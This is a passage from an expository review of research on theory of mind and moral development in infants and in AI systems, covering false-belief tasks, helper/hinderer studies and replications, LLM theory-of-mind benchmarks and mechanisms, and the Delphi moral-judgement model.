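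The study didn't test false belief. The ignorant bear had never seen the mouse in either box, so it had no mistaken belief about which one to search. To test false belief, the film would have to show the bear watching the mouse hide in the first box and then missing the move. ManyBabies 2 planned that as a later step, and the adult results justify trying it with adults. With toddlers, researchers first need to show that they can distinguish knowledge from ignorance, which is easier. Nativists can still point to the 2005 result, which used a different method, but the evidence that understanding of false beliefs comes before language is much weaker than it seemed in 2007.

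### Learning about minds from language

An empiricist alternative is that children learn about beliefs partly through language. The sentence "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" can be true even if the marble is in the box. A child who masters such sentences has a way to represent someone's false belief. Zimmer cites studies in which children's use of words such as "know" and "think" predicted how their theory of mind later developed. In Zimmer's own experiment, 27-month-olds heard that one character *knew* where an object was and another *thought* it was somewhere else. They looked more at the box the first character had indicated, but after being asked where the object was, they looked more at the other box, though this preference was weaker.

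Such a correlation could also arise because children who understand minds learn the words more easily. Deaf children provide a better comparison. Those with deaf parents usually grow up with a sign language from birth, while many with hearing parents get little language they can perceive in their first years. Kampis and colleagues cite studies in which deaf children with little early language differed from other children in predicting actions from beliefs. They also cite a 2020 study in which deaf children from deaf families succeeded, so deafness alone can't explain the difference. However, these studies measured anticipatory looking, the method whose results have proved hard to replicate.

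Evidence from adults in Nicaragua avoids that problem. Deaf people there have developed a new sign language since the late 1970s. Pyers and Senghas reported in 2009 that adults who had learned an early form of it as children used few signs for mental states and failed a false belief task that needed little language. Those whose language grew over the next two years also improved at the task. All of these adults had lived among other people for decades before they failed it, so social experience without a rich language had not been enough for them to pass.

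This suggests that text could be a good source for learning the part of theory of mind that concerns beliefs. It would not mean that all of theory of mind comes from language, since a person who can't pass a false belief task may still understand what others want and see.

### Language models and the transparent bag

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that some language models passed false belief tasks, though nobody had built them to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how people came to see theory of mind as a by-product of learning language on a large scale, and how quickly others disputed the strong form of that claim.

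The best-known challenge came from the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman, who made small changes to the tasks. In one standard item, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so after reading the label she should believe that the bag contains chocolate. Ullman changed the bag to transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't mislead her. A version of GPT-3 still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate.

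A model that worked out what Sam could see would have changed its answer to popcorn, while one that had learned the usual plot, in which a label misleads someone, would have kept the usual ending. The original item can't distinguish between these models, and because such stories are common in training text, passing it is weak evidence of competence.

Later, ExploreToM generated stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move things in many combinations, and searched for the ones that were hardest for models. GPT-4o got 9% of these right and Llama-3.1-70B got none. Because the stories were selected for difficulty, these scores exaggerate how often models fail on ordinary ones. Adults also get some altered items wrong, so a single failure doesn't prove that a model, or a person, lacks theory of mind.

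De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that reasoning models were consistently more robust to changes in wording and content. Among other tests, they wrote a new item for each of Ullman's principles, because the published ones might be in newer models' training data, and ran Claude with its reasoning turned on and off.

de Haan and colleagues think that these models find the correct answer more dependably but don't reason about minds in a fundamentally new way. If so, pretraining had already supplied most of what the models needed, and later training taught them to use it. The comparison is imperfect, since the companies that make the models allow researchers different amounts of control over them.

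### What patterns in text can explain

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of human performance could come from patterns in language alone by comparing 41 open-weight models with 613 people. In one passage, John puts a book in a box and someone moves it to a basket, either in front of John or while he is away. The passage ends "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". The model or person then supplies the next word.

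The researchers measured each model's preference in log-odds, as in the car wash study. A positive score means the model preferred the box, which is correct if John missed the move, and a negative score means it preferred the basket, which is correct if he saw it. Fourteen models were *sensitive* to what John knew: their scores reliably moved in the right direction between the two cases. A sensitive model can still give the wrong answer, just as most models in the car wash study took account of the car and still recommended walking.

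The best models chose correctly 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in network size. Neither the amount of training text nor training to follow instructions made a reliable difference once the researchers had allowed for size.

Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics explain some, but not all, of how people respond to what John knows. No model's answers depended as strongly on his presence as people's did. Even when the researchers predicted people's answers from a model's scores, adding whether John was present improved the prediction.

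The choice of verb had a different effect. Both people and models were more likely to choose the original location, as if John were mistaken, after "John thinks" than after "John looks". A speaker who agreed with John might have said "knows", so "thinks" suggests that he is wrong. The effect in people was well within the range of effects found in the models. Exposure to how people use the verb could therefore be enough to produce the human bias, though this doesn't prove that it does.

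The unexplained part isn't evidence for innate knowledge. The largest models in the main comparison had about 32 billion weights, and none reasoned before answering, so stronger models may close the gap. People also learn about minds by watching and dealing with one another, which text-only models can't do.

### A general mechanism for outdated information

Even a perfect score would leave open how a model gets its answers. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked inside two models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They wrote three kinds of problem with the same structure:

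- *Belief:* Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves. The owner then drives it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
- *Photograph:* someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue, and the owner then drives it to Juniper Lane. Where does the photograph show the truck?
- *Code:* a program copies a list of values and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

In each problem, something records an earlier state that no longer holds. In matching versions, the record is current because Alice sees the truck move, the photographer takes the picture after the move, or the program gives the list a second name instead of copying it, so any change shows up under both names.

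A transformer contains many *attention heads*, units that each select information from earlier words. To find which heads mattered, the researchers ran the model on two versions of a problem, copied one head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how much the answer changed. They repeated this for all 1,920 heads.

The heads formed two largely separate groups. Those about two thirds of the way through the network registered whether a belief, photograph or copy had diverged from the current situation, and later heads retrieved the answer. The effects of the two groups were additive. When both the divergence and the answer changed, the sum of the separate effects predicted the combined pattern with a correlation of 0.98.

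Mostly the same heads detected divergence in all three kinds of problem. Heads' effects on belief problems had a correlation of 0.76 with their effects on photograph problems and 0.90 with their effects on code problems. The researchers then extracted the signal that distinguished outdated from current information in one kind of problem and added it to the model while it worked on another. On belief questions, the photograph signal shifted the log-odds towards the alternative answer by 23.2, slightly more than the belief signal (20.9). The code signal shifted them by 15.6. Transfer in other directions was weaker. On photograph questions, for example, the code signal had 23% of the effect of the photograph signal.

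People seem to differ from these models. The right temporoparietal junction, a region of the human brain, responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, and neuroscientists commonly take this as evidence of specialised machinery for thinking about minds.

Whether the finding counts against theory of mind in models depends on what the term means. If it means predicting what someone will do from what they believe, a model can have it through a general mechanism. If it requires a broader understanding of how beliefs, desires and intentions combine, these problems can't show that a model has it, because solving them takes only a record of what was true earlier and a signal to consult that record. The finding counts more clearly against the claim that a learner needs a specialised mechanism to pass the false belief task. It also makes passing the task less impressive, for models and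 perhaps for children.

Specialised machinery need not be innate, either. Everything in Qwen's heads came from training, and training could have produced heads that responded only to beliefs. Likewise, a specialised region in an adult brain may result from years of practice. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out belief-specific circuits elsewhere in the models, and they used only three story templates and one coding template, each with a single change to track.

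### Stating a belief and using it

A model that can infer what someone knows may still fail to use that inference to predict or judge their behaviour. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories, each followed by three questions. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must answer whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

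The stories never mention what Mary sees or thinks, so the model has to work out that nobody can see into a closed can. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models. Guessing would give 50% on each question.

| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether the action was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
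| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

A score of 15% on the last question can't be bad luck. GPT-4o almost always based its judgement of Mary on the mould, which she couldn't have known about. In another story, a woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that her neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. When told to think step by step, it reasoned that the snake was dangerous and gave the same wrong answer.

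The scores in the first column probably overstate the models' ability. The main character in every story is unaware of the key fact, so a model that always answered "no" to the first question would score 100%. As with the conservation tasks, adding matched stories in which the character does know the fact would help check for this.

Still, reminding a model of its own first answer helped a good deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on actions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgements. It apparently had the information but often failed to use it without a reminder, the same weakness that prompts for the car wash question exposed. GPT-4o improved too, but reached only 42.2% on judgements.

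*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) defines the gap as a subtraction:

gap = accuracy on questions about mental states − accuracy on questions that apply them

In SimpleToM, GPT-5's gap is about 46 points (98.5 − 52.2, where 52.2 is the average of the last two columns). GPT-3.5's gap is only 18 points, but it did much worse on both kinds of question, so a small gap means little without the two scores.

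GPT-5 is the newest model with published SimpleToM scores, and models from late 2026 are much stronger. But *DialToM* (2026) found a similar gap in all 14 models it tested. It compares how well models infer a speaker's state of mind with how well they use it to forecast the conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the size of this effect was 0.24 to 0.33 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.87 to 0.90 for DeepSeek V3. Llama 3.1 8B had one of the smallest effects, but only because it scored close to chance on both tasks.

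The gap can also appear in a model's own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a player who correctly predicts that an opponent will choose rock and then plays scissors. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), 16 models that accept images had to coordinate with a partner through nonverbal signals. Telling them how many levels of "I think that you think" to reason through did not reliably change their behaviour. Most failed to produce consistent signals, and partners failed to act on the signals they received.

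Strong models can do better when the task states the belief as a goal. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf et al., 2026) reversed the Sally-Anne task. The model had to make a character believe something by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms, instead of answering questions about a story. To make Sally think that the marble is in the basket when it isn't, the model has to let her see it there, send her out and then move the marble.

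GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 such tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform people. It was about as good at creating false beliefs as at answering questions about them, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times lower when it had to create them. Slater and colleagues also moved the same problem between settings, for example from a hospital to a wedding reception. GPT-5's results varied more than people's across these settings, even though the setting doesn't affect who has seen what.

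## Helpers and hinderers: whether infants judge others before they are taught

Judging how people treat others differs from understanding what they want or believe. Parents and teachers spend years teaching children to make such judgements, but a six-month-old can't yet follow that teaching. If infants that young favoured someone who helps over someone who gets in the way, part of morality would seem to come before instruction. Psychologists have tested whether they do since 2007, usually with puppets or animated shapes, and their results conflict.

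### The hill experiment

In the best-known experiment, which Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published in 2007, infants watched a small stage with a green hill. A block with large eyes, the climber, tried twice to get up the hill and slid back both times. On the third try, either a helper block pushed it to the top, where the climber bounced up and down, or a hinderer block pushed it back to the bottom. After several rounds of both events, an experimenter held out the helper and the hinderer and noted which one the infant reached for.

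All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. They might simply have liked blocks that push things upwards, so the researchers also tested infants with a lifeless object in the climber's place. Those infants showed no preference between the block that pushed it up and the one that pushed it down. In another test, infants chose the helper over a neutral block, and a neutral block over the hinderer. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom concluded that the capacity to evaluate others by how they behave is "universal and unlearned".

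Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, proposed that infants chose the helper just because they liked the climber's bouncing, which happened only when the helper was there. They tested 48 ten-month-olds and varied where the climber bounced. When it bounced at the top, as in the 2007 study, 12 of 16 infants chose the helper. When it bounced at the bottom, 12 of 16 chose the hinderer, and when it bounced in both places, the infants split evenly. In a separate test without bouncing, 7 of 8 infants chose a neutral block over the helper. Scarf and colleagues think those infants disliked seeing the helper bump into the climber.

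These groups are small, but the difference between 12 infants choosing the helper in one group and 4 in another is too large to dismiss. A defender of the 2007 conclusion could answer that a climber bouncing at the bottom looks pleased to be there, so pushing it down might count as help. That doesn't explain the test without bouncing, in which the climber reached the top and most infants still didn't choose its helper.

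### Failed replications and ManyBabies 4

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the original result. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed twice to replicate the result of a related experiment in which a puppet struggles to open a box. In the original box experiment, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the puppet's helper. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animated films of the hill and had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

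ManyBabies 4, which Hamlin helped to lead, was a much larger attempt. Laboratories in 37 places showed infants the same films of the hill scene. They tested 1,018 infants and included 567 in the analysis. Of those who saw the social version, 49.34% chose the helper, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. Infants showed no preference at any age, nor did they show one in a non-social version.

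Even if only half of the 567 infants saw the social version, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, so these films did not produce a preference close to the one found in 2007. The researchers excluded a large share of the infants they tested (44%), but this could have hidden a preference only if infants who favoured the helper were more likely to be excluded. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* concludes that the preference in the hill scene is weaker than earlier estimates, develops later or doesn't exist.

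### Five-day-old infants

In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025), Geraci, Surian and colleagues, again including Hamlin, tested newborns who were five days old on average and had almost no experience of other people. Each newborn sat on a parent's lap at a hospital in Catania, Italy, and saw two short films side by side, each repeating for a minute. The films then swapped sides and ran for another minute. The researchers measured how long each newborn looked at each film.

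The characters were plain grey balls without faces. In the first experiment, one ball moved towards another and either stopped beside it or backed away. In the second, a ball tried twice to move up a simplified hill, and another ball then pushed it to the top or to the bottom. In the non-social versions, the ball being acted on never moved by itself. The third experiment repeated the social version of the second with new infants, following a plan the researchers had registered in advance.

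| Films | Version | Approach or helping, seconds | Avoidance or hindering, seconds | Newborns who looked longer at approach or helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance | Social | 44.5 | 25.1 | 14 of 18 |
| Approach and avoidance | Non-social | 30.6 | 30.8 | 8 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering | Social | 45.6 | 30.1 | 14 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering | Non-social | 31.6 | 37.5 | 6 of 18 |
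| Helping and hindering, repeated | Social | 45.2 | 28.2 | 14 of 18 |

Bouncing can't explain these results, because the ball in the helping film didn't bounce. Learning is also an unlikely explanation, because babies can't watch anyone help anyone else before birth and have had little chance to by five days old. Geraci and colleagues also point to an experiment suggesting that female chicks with no relevant visual experience avoid an aggressive animal more than its victim.

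The non-social version, which is the control for helping, is the weak point because it was run with only one group of 18 newborns. The researchers had planned to repeat it too, but the first author changed universities and lost access to newborns. During the first minute, the group looked longer at the ball being pushed down, for 22.8 seconds against 12.9, which does count against the idea that newborns simply like upward movement.

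But the control can't rule out a preference for movements that agree with each other. In the helping film, the first ball ends up going the way it seemed to be trying to go, and in the hindering film it goes the opposite way. The lifeless ball doesn't seem to be trying to go anywhere, so the push can't match or oppose an earlier effort. Geraci and colleagues accept that newborns may have responded to this agreement between movements rather than to anything moral.

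### How the results can all be true

*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, the broadest summary of the evidence, pools 181 results from 4,036 infants aged up to 32 months. It includes unpublished studies and covers comforting and fair sharing as well as helping. On average, 64% of infants preferred the kinder character, with an uncertainty range of 61% to 68%. Larger studies found smaller effects, and results differed between live shows and films.

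A rate of 64% is well above chance, but small experiments would often fail to detect it. In an experiment with 16 infants, at least 12 would have to choose the helper to match the results of Scarf and colleagues. If each infant had a 64% chance of choosing the helper, only about a quarter of such experiments would reach 12. In an experiment the size of Schlingloff and colleagues', half or fewer of the infants would choose the helper about 7% of the time, and half is what they found.

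The same arithmetic casts doubt on the size of the original effect. If the true rate was 64%, the probability that all 12 six-month-olds would choose the helper was:

0.64^12 ≈ 0.005

That is about one experiment in 200. Either Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom were lucky, or their live show worked much better than the average display.

ManyBabies 4 tested too many infants for chance alone to explain the gap between its result and a rate of 64%. Frank, who took part in the project, offers two explanations in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). The earlier positive results may have been false or have had some other cause, such as the bouncing. Or the preference may be real, but these films, which some people thought too fast, may have failed to bring it out. ManyBabies 4 used only one set of films, and Frank notes that the procedure made a large difference to the results in ManyBabies 1, an earlier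 project of the same kind.

Other researchers suspect that reaching is a poor measure, since each infant gets one choice and may grab a block for any reason. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* measured looking instead and did find a preference. It also used a different scene, in which one character loses a ball and another returns it or takes it away. But across the pooled studies, neither the measure nor the type of scene made much difference, so the use of reaching can be at most part of the explanation.

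The newborn study conflicts less with the null result from ManyBabies 4 than it seems to. Newborns looked longer at helping while it was happening, and didn't have to remember which ball had helped and choose it afterwards. An infant could find helping more interesting to watch and still have no preference between two blocks on a tray. However, with only 18 newborns in each group, the true difference in looking may be much smaller than reported.

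The average of 64% may be too high for the same reason. The pooled analysis found no sign of publication bias, but effects shrink as samples grow, as one would expect if some small studies with disappointing results had gone unreported. This pattern could also arise if small studies used live shows more often. Infants seem most likely to have a modest preference for helpers that depends heavily on the display, though ManyBabies 4 leaves real doubt about whether the hill display produces one.

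### Noticing, preferring and judging

Much of the disagreement about innate morality comes from treating these three as one ability:

- *Noticing* means telling helping apart from hindering.
- *Preferring* means being drawn to the helper or put off by the hinderer.
- *Judging* means taking the helper's act to be right and the hinderer's to be wrong.

The best evidence is for noticing. It includes the newborns' looking times and other work suggesting that older infants draw conclusions from who helps whom. In one experiment from *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, infants watched a character help three others equally often but give B priority over A, and C priority over B. The researchers then measured whom infants expected the character to help first when only A and C, whom they had not seen together, needed help. The task requires infants to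 keep track of relationships, but not to approve or disapprove of anyone.

The evidence that infants prefer helpers is weaker, for the reasons above, and any preference may not be a liking for helpers. In a 2010 study that Scarf and colleagues describe, three-month-olds looked at the helper and a neutral character for about the same time, 8.6 and 8.2 seconds. When shown a neutral character and the hinderer, they looked at the neutral one for 12.3 seconds and the hinderer for 2.9. Hamlin and colleagues took this as an early sensitivity to bad behaviour. Scarf and colleagues suggested that three-month-olds may just find bouncing less appealing than older infants do.

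None of these experiments shows that infants judge others. An adult can prefer a cheerful colleague to a gloomy one without thinking gloom is wrong, and a preference for helpful company would be useful even to an infant with no idea of right and wrong. Moral competence would also require sensitivity to other people's intentions, for example. Geraci and colleagues cite experiments that separate intentions from outcomes, but these are complicated and mostly involve infants near the end of their first year or older, who have had time to learn. In the study that measured looking, eleven-month-olds did not reliably evaluate characters that sometimes helped and sometimes hindered.

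Ruffman and Kong (2026), in *A sociomoral quarrel*, review the main kinds of evidence for an innate moral core, including studies of helping, empathy, fairness and aggression. They argue that each kind has problems of replication or interpretation and that none clearly requires moral understanding. They place the earliest clear evidence of it at about 18 to 24 months, when children begin to recognise themselves and to distinguish themselves from others. Before then, in their view, a child cannot understand that another person is sad and feel for that person.

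Their critique is convincing against the claim that infants judge others, but weaker against the narrow claim that they notice helping, since a newborn could have an unlearned interest in helping that isn't moral. A late start wouldn't show that morality is learned either, because by 18 months a child has had plenty of time for both maturation and learning. For this reason, Dahl and Killen (2018), in *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy*, want to drop the opposition between innate and learned. They hold that every developmental change involves both genes and environment. They also think that infants behave in ways that resemble later moral behaviour without judging acts to be right or wrong.

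*Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* continues the nativist case by proposing a set of core moral concepts. It treats as central the question of whether children acquire morality through a mechanism specific to morality. The newborn results don't yet help answer that question. Geraci and colleagues suggest that the visual system may pick out social interactions from cues such as which way bodies face and whether they move together. Such a mechanism could be innate and specialised for social scenes but have no moral content.

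### Neural networks and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

To judge a helper, an infant first has to see that the climber wants to reach the top. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests whether neural networks can work out such goals from films of simple shapes moving around a grid. Each test starts with eight short films in which one shape, the agent, behaves consistently. Two possible endings follow, one of which doesn't fit that behaviour. As in the tests of V-JEPA, prediction error is the measure of surprise, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

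The test of preferences comes from a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. Infants saw a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys switched places, infants looked longer if the hand went left again, to the bear, than if it went right, to the ball. They seemed to expect the hand to follow the ball, not to return to the same spot.

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the benchmark's films to 11-month-olds. The table compares the infants' results on four tasks with the scores of a network that Gandhi and colleagues trained to predict the next frame.

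| What a viewer should expect | Infants | Network, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| An agent goes to its usual object, even in a new place | Looked longer at the wrong ending | 47.6 |
| A new agent may not share the first one's preference | No reliable difference | 50.3 |
| An agent may settle for another object if its favourite is blocked off | No reliable difference | 74.0 |
| An agent that has moved efficiently will not take a needless detour | Looked longer at the wrong ending | 99.2 |

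The network was excellent at predicting short paths but did not account for preferences. In about 70% of trials, it predicted that the agent would go to whichever object was closer. A second network, which predicted movements instead of pictures, scored only 26.3% on preferences because it predicted that the agent would return to the old location. Gandhi and colleagues had supplied 28,000 practice episodes, including 10,000 in which an agent kept choosing the same object from close by. The infants needed only the eight introductory films, though they also had 11 months of experience with people.

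The infants did not do better than the network on every task. Their result on preferences only just reached statistical significance in the larger of two experiments. They also showed no sign of linking a preference to a particular agent, so the network's 50.3% on that task is not evidence that it lacked an ability infants have.

In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold tested a different general-purpose design, a video transformer, on the benchmark. It closed much of the gap with infants, although its errors still revealed weaknesses. Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) report in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* that it scored 82.1% on preferences and 89.8% on blocked goals. The transformer had no built-in concept of preference, so the earlier failures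 did not show that a network needs one.

Building in structure can work too. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes a program that represents agents, goals and costs from the start and infers the goal that best explains an agent's movements. It depends on priors its designers chose and on knowledge of the particular tasks. Its success shows that this built-in structure is enough for these films but doesn't show that it is necessary.

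Li, Yasuda and colleagues then added scenes of helping and hindering. An agent heads for an object, and a second agent either removes a barrier from its path or puts one there, while a third does nothing. Afterwards, the first agent should approach the helper rather than the bystander, or the bystander rather than the hinderer. A transformer trained on 12 kinds of simpler practice scene and on the practice films from the older benchmark performed poorly on the new tasks overall. The researchers take this as a sign that complex social interactions are hard to learn about from visual data alone.

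This doesn't show whether the transformer lacked a moral sense, because the task didn't test for one. A network can predict that an agent will approach its helper without itself favouring the helper. Infants don't always show both the preference and the expectation either. In the 2007 study, ten-month-olds chose the helper and looked longer when the climber approached the hinderer, but six-month-olds chose the helper without showing that expectation. The networks were also small and trained on artificial films, so their scores are weak evidence about the large multimodal models of late 2026.

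### Do machines need a moral starting point?

To argue from infants to machines, one has to show that infants have unlearned moral knowledge, that children could not become moral without it, and that machines are like children in this respect. The experiments on helpers bear only on the first step. At most, they suggest that newborns have an unlearned tendency to look at one kind of interaction more than another, which is much less than moral knowledge. Even if ManyBabies 4 had found a strong preference for helpers, the other two steps would still need separate support. Its null result also doesn't show that morality can be learned from data.

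A tendency to look at helping could still matter a great deal to a child. Like a chick's tendency to follow a conspicuous object, it would steer the infant towards experiences worth learning from, and small differences in attention could add up over months. A language model doesn't choose what it learns from during pretraining, since its developers select the text. The closest counterpart to the newborn's bias may therefore be this selection of training data, which doesn't require the network to have any moral knowledge before training.

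## Delphi: moral judgement learned from 1.7 million human verdicts

The experiments on helpers test for morality in infants who have had no moral teaching. Nativists also argue that older children, who have been taught a lot about morality, seem to know more than they were taught. Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, is relevant to this second argument because it learned to judge everyday actions from examples of human verdicts, without being given any moral rules.

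### The poverty of the moral stimulus

The legal scholar John Mikhail modelled the argument on Chomsky's. It relies on cases like the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it is permissible to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but wrong to push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. In both cases one person dies instead of five, but the first death is a side effect of the rescue and the second is the means to it. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, it can be wrong to intend a harm that it would be permissible to cause as a foreseen side effect. Cushman (2014), in *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, regards it as well established that people's judgements follow this pattern.

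Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, explains the trolley verdicts by unconscious knowledge of two legal rules. One prohibits intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact without consent, and the other is double effect. The argument that such knowledge is innate runs as follows:

1. Children's verdicts on new cases depend on such things as whether a harm was a means or a side effect.
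2. To reach these verdicts, children need rules that involve abstract concepts such as intention and cause.
3. Adults rarely teach these rules, and many could not state them.
4. Imitation, praise, blame and other known kinds of learning could not produce the rules from what children see and hear.
5. Therefore something innate contributes to them.
6. This contribution is a moral faculty, comparable to the language faculty that Chomsky proposed.

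Mikhail claimed only that the evidence gave this conclusion at least modest support.

### Replies to Mikhail

The philosopher Chandra Sripada objects to step 2, arguing that children learn simple instructions, such as to share their toys and not to hit others, which adults teach them all the time. Mikhail answers that even young children's judgements are more like a legal code, with abstract theories of crime, contract and responsibility for others.

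Both could be partly right. Cushman and Young (2011) suggest that the difference between means and side effects enters moral judgement through the ordinary process of working out what someone intended. A child who had learned only that it is wrong to hurt people on purpose, and who could tell what was done on purpose, would judge the trolley cases differently from one another without a moral rule about means. This undermines step 6 but not step 5, since the ability to recognise intentions may be partly innate. But intentions can be hard to recognise. Diverting the trolley saves five people and kills one, so a child has to decide which effect the person intended. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) propose in *Presumed Innocent?* that people start by presuming the good effect was the intended one.

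Other critics focus on step 4. In *Moral Nativism*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that adults organise children's learning environment, so children get richer evidence than explicit lessons alone would provide. Sterelny agrees with nativists that the capacity to think about norms develops reliably and is probably an adaptation, but finds no persuasive poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for it.

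The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, explains how children could learn rules that nobody states. She distinguishes learning *about* people, as a baker learns about flour, from learning *from* people, which means acquiring what they already know. People can be learned from without trying to teach. A father who is upset when his daughter hoards her toys reveals a norm of sharing, whether or not he means to. Heyes says that norms "leak" in this way, and cites a study of parents talking about a picture book with their children. The parents endorsed helping outsiders as often as helping members of a character's own group, but they mentioned fairness more when explaining why group members should be helped. Four-year-olds also express a stronger obligation to help members of their own group.

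According to Heyes, a real test of poverty of the stimulus would have to show that children's surroundings lack the necessary information, and should also show that the ability varies with genes and not with experience. This requires records of what children see and hear at home, and moral psychologists have collected few.

In 2016, the philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues proposed a learning mechanism to explain why many rules forbid doing something but not allowing it to happen. Suppose a parent corrects a child five times for making a mess. The child could infer a narrow rule against making messes, or a broad one against making them or leaving them there. If only half of the cases that the broad rule covers involve making a mess, the size principle favours the narrow rule by 2^5, or 32 to 1. Five corrections are therefore enough for the child to learn the narrow rule without being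 told that leaving a mess is allowed.

As with the toy animals, these odds hold only if the examples are a fair sample, but parents may be more likely to notice a child who is throwing things on the floor. The child must also already be able to distinguish doing from allowing, so the mechanism explains how a child chooses between rules but not where the concepts in them come from. In *Moral Nativism*, Rex and Abrantes (2016) find little evidence for an innate moral grammar of the kind linguists propose for language, but think that people learn moral rules so easily that the brain must be prepared for it in some way.

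### How Delphi learned

The Allen Institute put Delphi online in October 2021, and its makers published a journal article about it in 2025. According to Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, training had three stages:

1. Google pretrained T5-11B, a transformer with 11 billion weights, on a large amount of text.
2. Researchers trained it further on questions about common sense, which produced a model called UNICORN.
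3. Delphi's makers trained UNICORN on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral verdicts.

The second stage was included because moral judgement often depends on physical facts. A person has to know what electricity does to tell that it is wrong to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin.

The Norm Bank combines four older collections.

| Collection | Examples | Contents |
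|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Rules of thumb about everyday situations |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Social media posts, marked for offensive content |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Clear-cut everyday scenarios |

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) explains that crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, supplied the verdicts, and that the Norm Bank includes them unchanged. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

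The 1.7 million examples came from a smaller number of human judgements, which software expanded by adding context, turning statements into questions and reversing rules. For example, it changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to say that doing so is rude, and paired the new statement with an answer that disagrees.

Delphi classifies a described action as good, bad or up to the individual, and adds a short comment such as "it's rude". For a statement such as "women cannot be scientists", it agrees or disagrees and adds a comment. Training reduced the usual loss on verdicts instead of ordinary text. If Delphi's verdicts depend on harm, intention or fairness, it is because the crowdworkers' verdicts did, or because the model had already learned such distinctions from text.

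### Scores against the models of the time

To measure accuracy, Jiang and colleagues took 1,000 examples that Delphi had not trained on and had three crowdworkers judge whether each answer was plausible. The table gives the percentage of answers that a majority judged plausible.

| Model | Examples of verdicts it received | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 60.2 |
| GPT-3 | At most 30, in the prompt | 82.8 |
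| GPT-3.5 | None | 79.4 |
| GPT-4 | None | 79.5 |
| Delphi | The Norm Bank | 92.8 |

All these models are several generations old, so their scores are now of historical interest. Jiang and colleagues took the scores as a sign that developers need to teach morality explicitly. But a handful of examples, far too few to teach GPT-3 right from wrong, raised its score by more than 22 points. GPT-3 probably learned from them what kind of answer the crowdworkers expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given no examples for the scores reported here, so part of Delphi's lead over them may also come from familiarity with the format.

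Delphi needed few examples from the Norm Bank to score well. On an automatic measure, it scored 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the bank, or about 1,700 examples, and 93.2% after training on all of it. The measure is lenient because it counts "good" and "up to the individual" as the same answer, and a model could earn part of its score by guessing the more common class. Even so, most of what Delphi needed seems to have come from its earlier training on text and common sense.

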